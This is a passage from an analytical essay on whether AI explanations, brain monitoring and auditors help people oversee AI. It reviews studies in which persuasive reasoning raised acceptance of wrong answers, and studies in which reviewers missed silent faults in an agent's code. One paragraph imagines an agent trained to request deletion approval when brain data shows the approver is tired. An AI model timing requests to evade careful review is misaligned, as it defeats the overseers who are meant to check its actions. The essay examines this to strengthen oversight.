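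The same researchers offer two remedies, both of which worked with high accuracy. They trained a decoder for attempted speech to ignore imagined speech, and they locked an imagined-speech decoder so that it opens only when the user thinks of a particular keyword. Card's participant also has a privacy mode that stops the system from recording his data. These protections suit a device meant to say what its user wants to say, but they don't fit passive monitoring at work, which is meant to detect states that the person has not chosen to report. An employee could switch the monitor off, but an employer who wanted to know about lapses of attention might not allow it.

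The machine can also influence the person. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites research in which a more autonomous system outperformed direct control through a brain interface, but users preferred to have more control. Musk says a close connection would protect people from machines gaining power over them. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him describing the aim as a "democratization of intelligence". Whether it had that effect would depend on who controlled the connection and what the AI could do with the signals.

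Suppose a company trains an agent to get its requests approved quickly and lets it see from brain data when the approver is tired. Training could teach the agent to ask for permission to delete things when she is least likely to check, even if nobody intended this. The company would do better to keep her brain data from the agent and use it, with her consent, only to delay the request until she or a colleague can review it properly.

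## Do people work better with an AI when they can see its reasoning?

A fully attentive reviewer still has to judge whether an agent's request is sound. Premise 5 of the argument for looking inside an AI is that people who see readings of its reasoning will accept more of its good work and less of its bad work. An explanation that only makes people trust the AI more may not have this effect, and it can make the team perform worse.

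Suppose an AI gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases, and a person who rejects its advice reaches the right answer by herself 70% of the time. Without an explanation, she accepts 85% of the right advice (68 cases) and half of the wrong advice (10 cases). She rejects the other 12 pieces of right advice and 10 pieces of wrong advice, so the team's score is

68 + (12 × 0.7) + (10 × 0.7) = 83.4

Now suppose an explanation persuades her to accept 95% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice. The score becomes

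76 + (4 × 0.7) + (5 × 0.7) = 82.3

She follows the AI in 91 cases instead of 78, and the team gets more answers wrong. Measuring only trust or agreement would make the explanation look like a success.

If a is the share of right advice she accepts and b is the share of wrong advice she accepts, then

score = 70 + 24a − 14b

If she accepted ten percentage points more of both the AI's correct advice and its wrong advice, her score would rise by one point, because the AI is more accurate than she is. The explanation did harm because it persuaded her more when the AI was wrong. She would score 80 by always accepting the advice and 94 by accepting it only when it was right, so the large gains come from telling good advice from bad.

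### Agreeing more and using less of what one knows

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested what happens when a person knows something the AI does not. In the preregistered experiment, 752 participants predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates. A formula determined the right answers from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on personality fit. Participants saw all three ratings for 20 candidates and only education and experience for the other 20. The AI never had the personality fit rating, and the researchers told participants so.

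For each candidate, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final prediction. They earned money for each right answer but did not learn which answers were right. One group saw only the recommendation. Two others also saw the AI's reasoning, one in a short version and the other in a long version.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, two ratings | Agreement with the AI, three ratings | Gain in accuracy from the third rating |
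|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Everyone agreed with the AI less often once they had the extra rating, as they should have. But people who saw its reasoning kept following more of its advice and benefited less from information only they had. The length of the reasoning did not significantly affect how often people agreed with the AI.

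Part of the difference in gains may come from a higher starting point, since seeing the reasoning had modestly improved accuracy when participants and the AI had the same information. A smaller gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse final result. The effect is still worrying for collaboration, because people often contribute local knowledge that the AI lacks.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) examines explanations that give the range of input values over which a decision would change. These explanations increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, but only when people could see all the important inputs. Greater reliance is not necessarily an improvement.

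### Right and wrong answers, counted separately

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was right, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Palod and colleagues ran their own experiment with 125 high-school graduates and the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight of the model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were meant to be too hard for participants to check by solving them. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for good judgement.

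One group saw only the model's answers. The other groups also saw its reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote these arguments afterwards, without seeing how the first model had reached its answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
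| Reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Showing people the case for the answer raised acceptance of both, which fits the conclusion better. Each group had only 25 people, so a seven-point difference in acceptance of wrong answers is about seven judgements and could easily be chance.

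The ranking of the two best formats also depends on how often the AI is right. If their acceptance rates carried over to the opening example, where the AI is right 80% of the time, reasoning would score 80.4 and the balanced case 79.7. The balanced case would score higher if the AI were usually wrong.

The ratings of helpfulness are more troubling. Participants said 83% of the time that the one-sided case helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although the case had nothing to do with that process. They said the same of the model's reasoning 56.5% of the time. When people called the reasoning helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, though only about half of the answers in the study were correct. These results strongly support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that human approval is not a test of faithfulness.

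People can also accept an AI's mistakes when it gives no explanation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on 122 questions for which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 questions it got wrong. The same imbalance did not appear when people were given parts of a question to solve without seeing the model's answers.

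### Finding the mistake

An explanation could still help if it gave people a place to look for errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, inserted one error into some otherwise correct pieces of reasoning and asked 50 people to find it. Plain step-by-step reasoning worked best. With this format, people who noticed an error identified the right step 95.5% of the time, and people wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct examples. When the reasoning began with a plan and then carried it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

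Participants preferred the planned format by 13 votes to 11, which is too close to mean much. They chose a different format, which broke each problem into smaller questions, as the best for critical evaluation. It helped them locate real errors, with a success rate of 90.5%, but it also produced the most false alarms of any format (20.8%). Designers who choose a format by asking users what they like could therefore end up with one that makes checking harder.

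An agent's mistake may not appear in its explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a fault that made automatic checks fail in others, and had a silent fault that passed the checks in the rest. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and run the code, test it with their own inputs, and question the agent.

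Participants still missed 43 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Participants who were more skilled in Python got better results, but those with more experience with AI agents did not.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one success may be enough to make people relax. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish the faults people fixed from those they missed, which is another reason to be cautious about monitoring reviewers' bodies or brains.

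Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare explanations, so we can't tell from their result whether a good one would have helped, only how much it would have to overcome. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. An agent that explained its plan well could make people even less inclined to look at the code.

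### Learning when the AI fails

A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence did not change this. The combination did better than either alone when the person was already more accurate than the AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 told participants whether their answers were right. Teams given explanations but no such feedback scored 0.31 standard deviations below their better member. Teams given both scored 0.3 above, though the uncertainty ranged from 0.18 below to 0.48 above. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

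That pattern makes sense, because people need to learn the right answers to discover which kinds of explanation go with mistakes. Otherwise, they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. The evidence is tentative, because only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study randomly assigned people to get feedback. People will also rarely get feedback in the work where readings of an AI's internals would matter most, since nobody can quickly check whether that work is right.

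People may sometimes do better with a warning about when the AI fails than with an account of how it reasons. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 participants to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants got advice from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers also trained a decision tree on the AI's mistakes to sort cases into groups of similar people, and they showed one set of participants how often the AI had been right about each group.

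People without AI advice were right 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for people who saw only the AI's predictions. Those who also saw its accuracy for similar people scored 81.5%, and those who saw its stated confidence scored 82.5%. Both of these groups did significantly better than people without advice, and slightly better than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Participants received feedback after every decision, which may have helped.

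The researchers chose the cases so that these figures were misleading for half of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a low figure were less likely to follow it than people who saw only its predictions, and people who saw a high figure were more likely to. No group reported understanding the AI better, so reliance can improve without better understanding. But people relied on the warning about as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

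Experience with an AI may not replace warnings about its limitations. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment came with a heat map and a reliability score. The study compared several introductions to the system. Only one that disclosed the AI's limitations, including how small changes to a photograph could change the result, reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual assessments followed the AI's performance. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

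### Giving users a view of the latent space

Very few experiments have shown readings from a language model's activations to ordinary users. In one of them, *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn asked people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. They had found directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) by taking the difference between a model's average activations under opposite instructions. They scored the activation at the last token of each user's instructions along these directions, then showed the user the scores in a circular diagram before the user talked to the chatbot.

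Users who saw the diagram trusted the chatbot more than those who didn't, but they did not revise their instructions differently. A useful diagram should lower trust in a chatbot that scores high for sycophancy and raise it in a better one, and an average increase can't show whether this happened. Karny and colleagues also report that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits, but the study judged their answers against the activation scores, which are also predictions. People could have disagreed with the diagram and still been right about how the chatbot would behave in a conversation.

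Other tools let users explore, such as the interactive map of images in Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), *From Embeddings to Exploration*. Users can choose any point on the map, including points between known images. A generative network turns the point into a new image, and the map shows how an image classifier labels it. Sixteen computer scientists compared this map with a static one. The interactive map made them substantially better at working out what change to an image would change its label, though the static map sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly. The interactive map comes from the generative network's latent space, not the classifier's. The researchers warn that it does not faithfully show how the classifier makes decisions, but it is good for forming guesses that someone then tests.

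*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting people rewrite the explanation. The system summarises a neural network as a short tree of rules, such as a blood pressure threshold for predicting heart disease. When a user changes the rules, the system converts them into an equivalent network. In a study with 43 people, being able to edit the rules, rather than only read them, improved both people's understanding of the model and how well it fitted their own knowledge. These edits change the model for every case, whereas a physician who corrects a concept bottleneck model's score affects only one case.

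The design also makes an edited explanation faithful, unlike most explanations, because the user's rules become the model. But a model that fits its user's beliefs isn't necessarily more accurate. In a preliminary study, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. To limit the loss of accuracy, the finished system suggests better thresholds and arrangements of the rules, which kept performance close to the best possible. The system works for problems with a few meaningful inputs, such as predicting house prices, and would be hard to extend to a day of programming.

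### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An impressive case of people learning from a latent space comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play, is much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human players did not use. They took positions in which AlphaZero had chosen one plan over a worse one, and looked for a direction along which the better plan's activations scored higher at every step, using as few of the activations as possible.

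To find out which of the many candidates were teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each one and tested it on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than activations from human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. In one example, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the enemy king so it could later give up its queen for long-term advantage, which goes against normal principles.

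The four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All of them improved, though one went from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Across the 13 concepts, results improved on eight and got worse on two. The study had no control group, so the later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

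If the effect is real, people can learn things from a network's internals that they could not have specified in advance. That would be a great benefit, but it is different from learning when to rely on an AI. The grandmasters solved a puzzle by choosing AlphaZero's move, which is nearly always a good one, so they were not learning to recognise its mistakes. They could also test a new idea by playing it out on the board, but an engineer deciding whether to let an agent change a live database cannot safely test the change by making it.

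### Would faithful explanations do better?

Most of these studies used explanations that may or may not have been faithful to the model's computation. Chen, Gao and Liang edited the AI's reasoning before showing it, keeping only lines of thought that led to its recommendation. Lim and colleagues say they do not treat written reasoning as a record of the model's computation. These results are therefore evidence against showing users persuasive text, but we can't tell from them what effect faithful explanations would have.

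Seeing an AI's reasoning could help people catch its mistakes. A faithful and sufficiently complete explanation of a wrong answer has to include whatever went wrong, so a reader could find it, while an unfaithful one can leave it out. People do respond to visible problems in an explanation. Palod and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanations contained inconsistencies.

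But they also cite a study in which people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with faithful ones when they saw only one at a time, as users nearly always do. When Lim and colleagues put errors in plain view, how well people located them still depended heavily on the format. A faithful explanation makes it possible to find a fault, but a busy person may still miss it.

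A direct test would randomly assign people to see faithful or unfaithful explanations of the same outputs and record how often they accepted correct and incorrect advice. Researchers could build models with known mechanisms for the test, since nobody can yet be sure that an explanation of a large language model is complete.

### Relying on someone else's reading

Users might not need to read explanations themselves. Specialists or automated auditors could examine a model's internals and give users a short verdict, such as a warning that a particular piece of advice needs checking. Patients similarly rely on radiologists to read their scans, and Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues note that good human teams depend on members knowing who knows what, so they can take each question to the right person.

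Suppose an auditor in the opening example flags 60% of the wrong advice and, by mistake, 5% of the right advice. The person accepts everything else and decides the flagged cases herself. If these are no harder for her than other cases, the team's score is

70 + (24 × 0.95) − (14 × 0.4) = 87.2

That beats the 83.4 she scored by judging the advice herself, and she did it without reading any explanations. But if the auditor flagged 20% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, the score would be 78, which is worse than always following the AI. Behzad and colleagues tested something similar. Their decision tree acted as a simple auditor of the AI, though it learned from the AI's mistakes rather than its activations. Its good warnings helped people, but its misleading reassurance hurt them.

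Users would therefore need to know the auditor's error rates and what its verdict covers. METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's models, for example, rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities. A certificate reading only "low risk" would omit this, so users wouldn't know when to stop relying on it. Users also couldn't tell from a judgement about a whole model whether to accept a particular change to a database.

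Automated auditors could keep up with agents far better than people can, but they are also AI systems and might share the faults of the models they examine. Human specialists may depend on the developer for access and payment. Either way, someone independent has to test the auditor on systems with planted faults.

An auditor also can't supply knowledge that only the user has. In the hiring experiment, it might have confirmed that the AI was weighing education and experience as it claimed, but the recommendation would still have ignored personality fit. A useful verdict would state which information the AI had used, so the person deciding could see what was missing.
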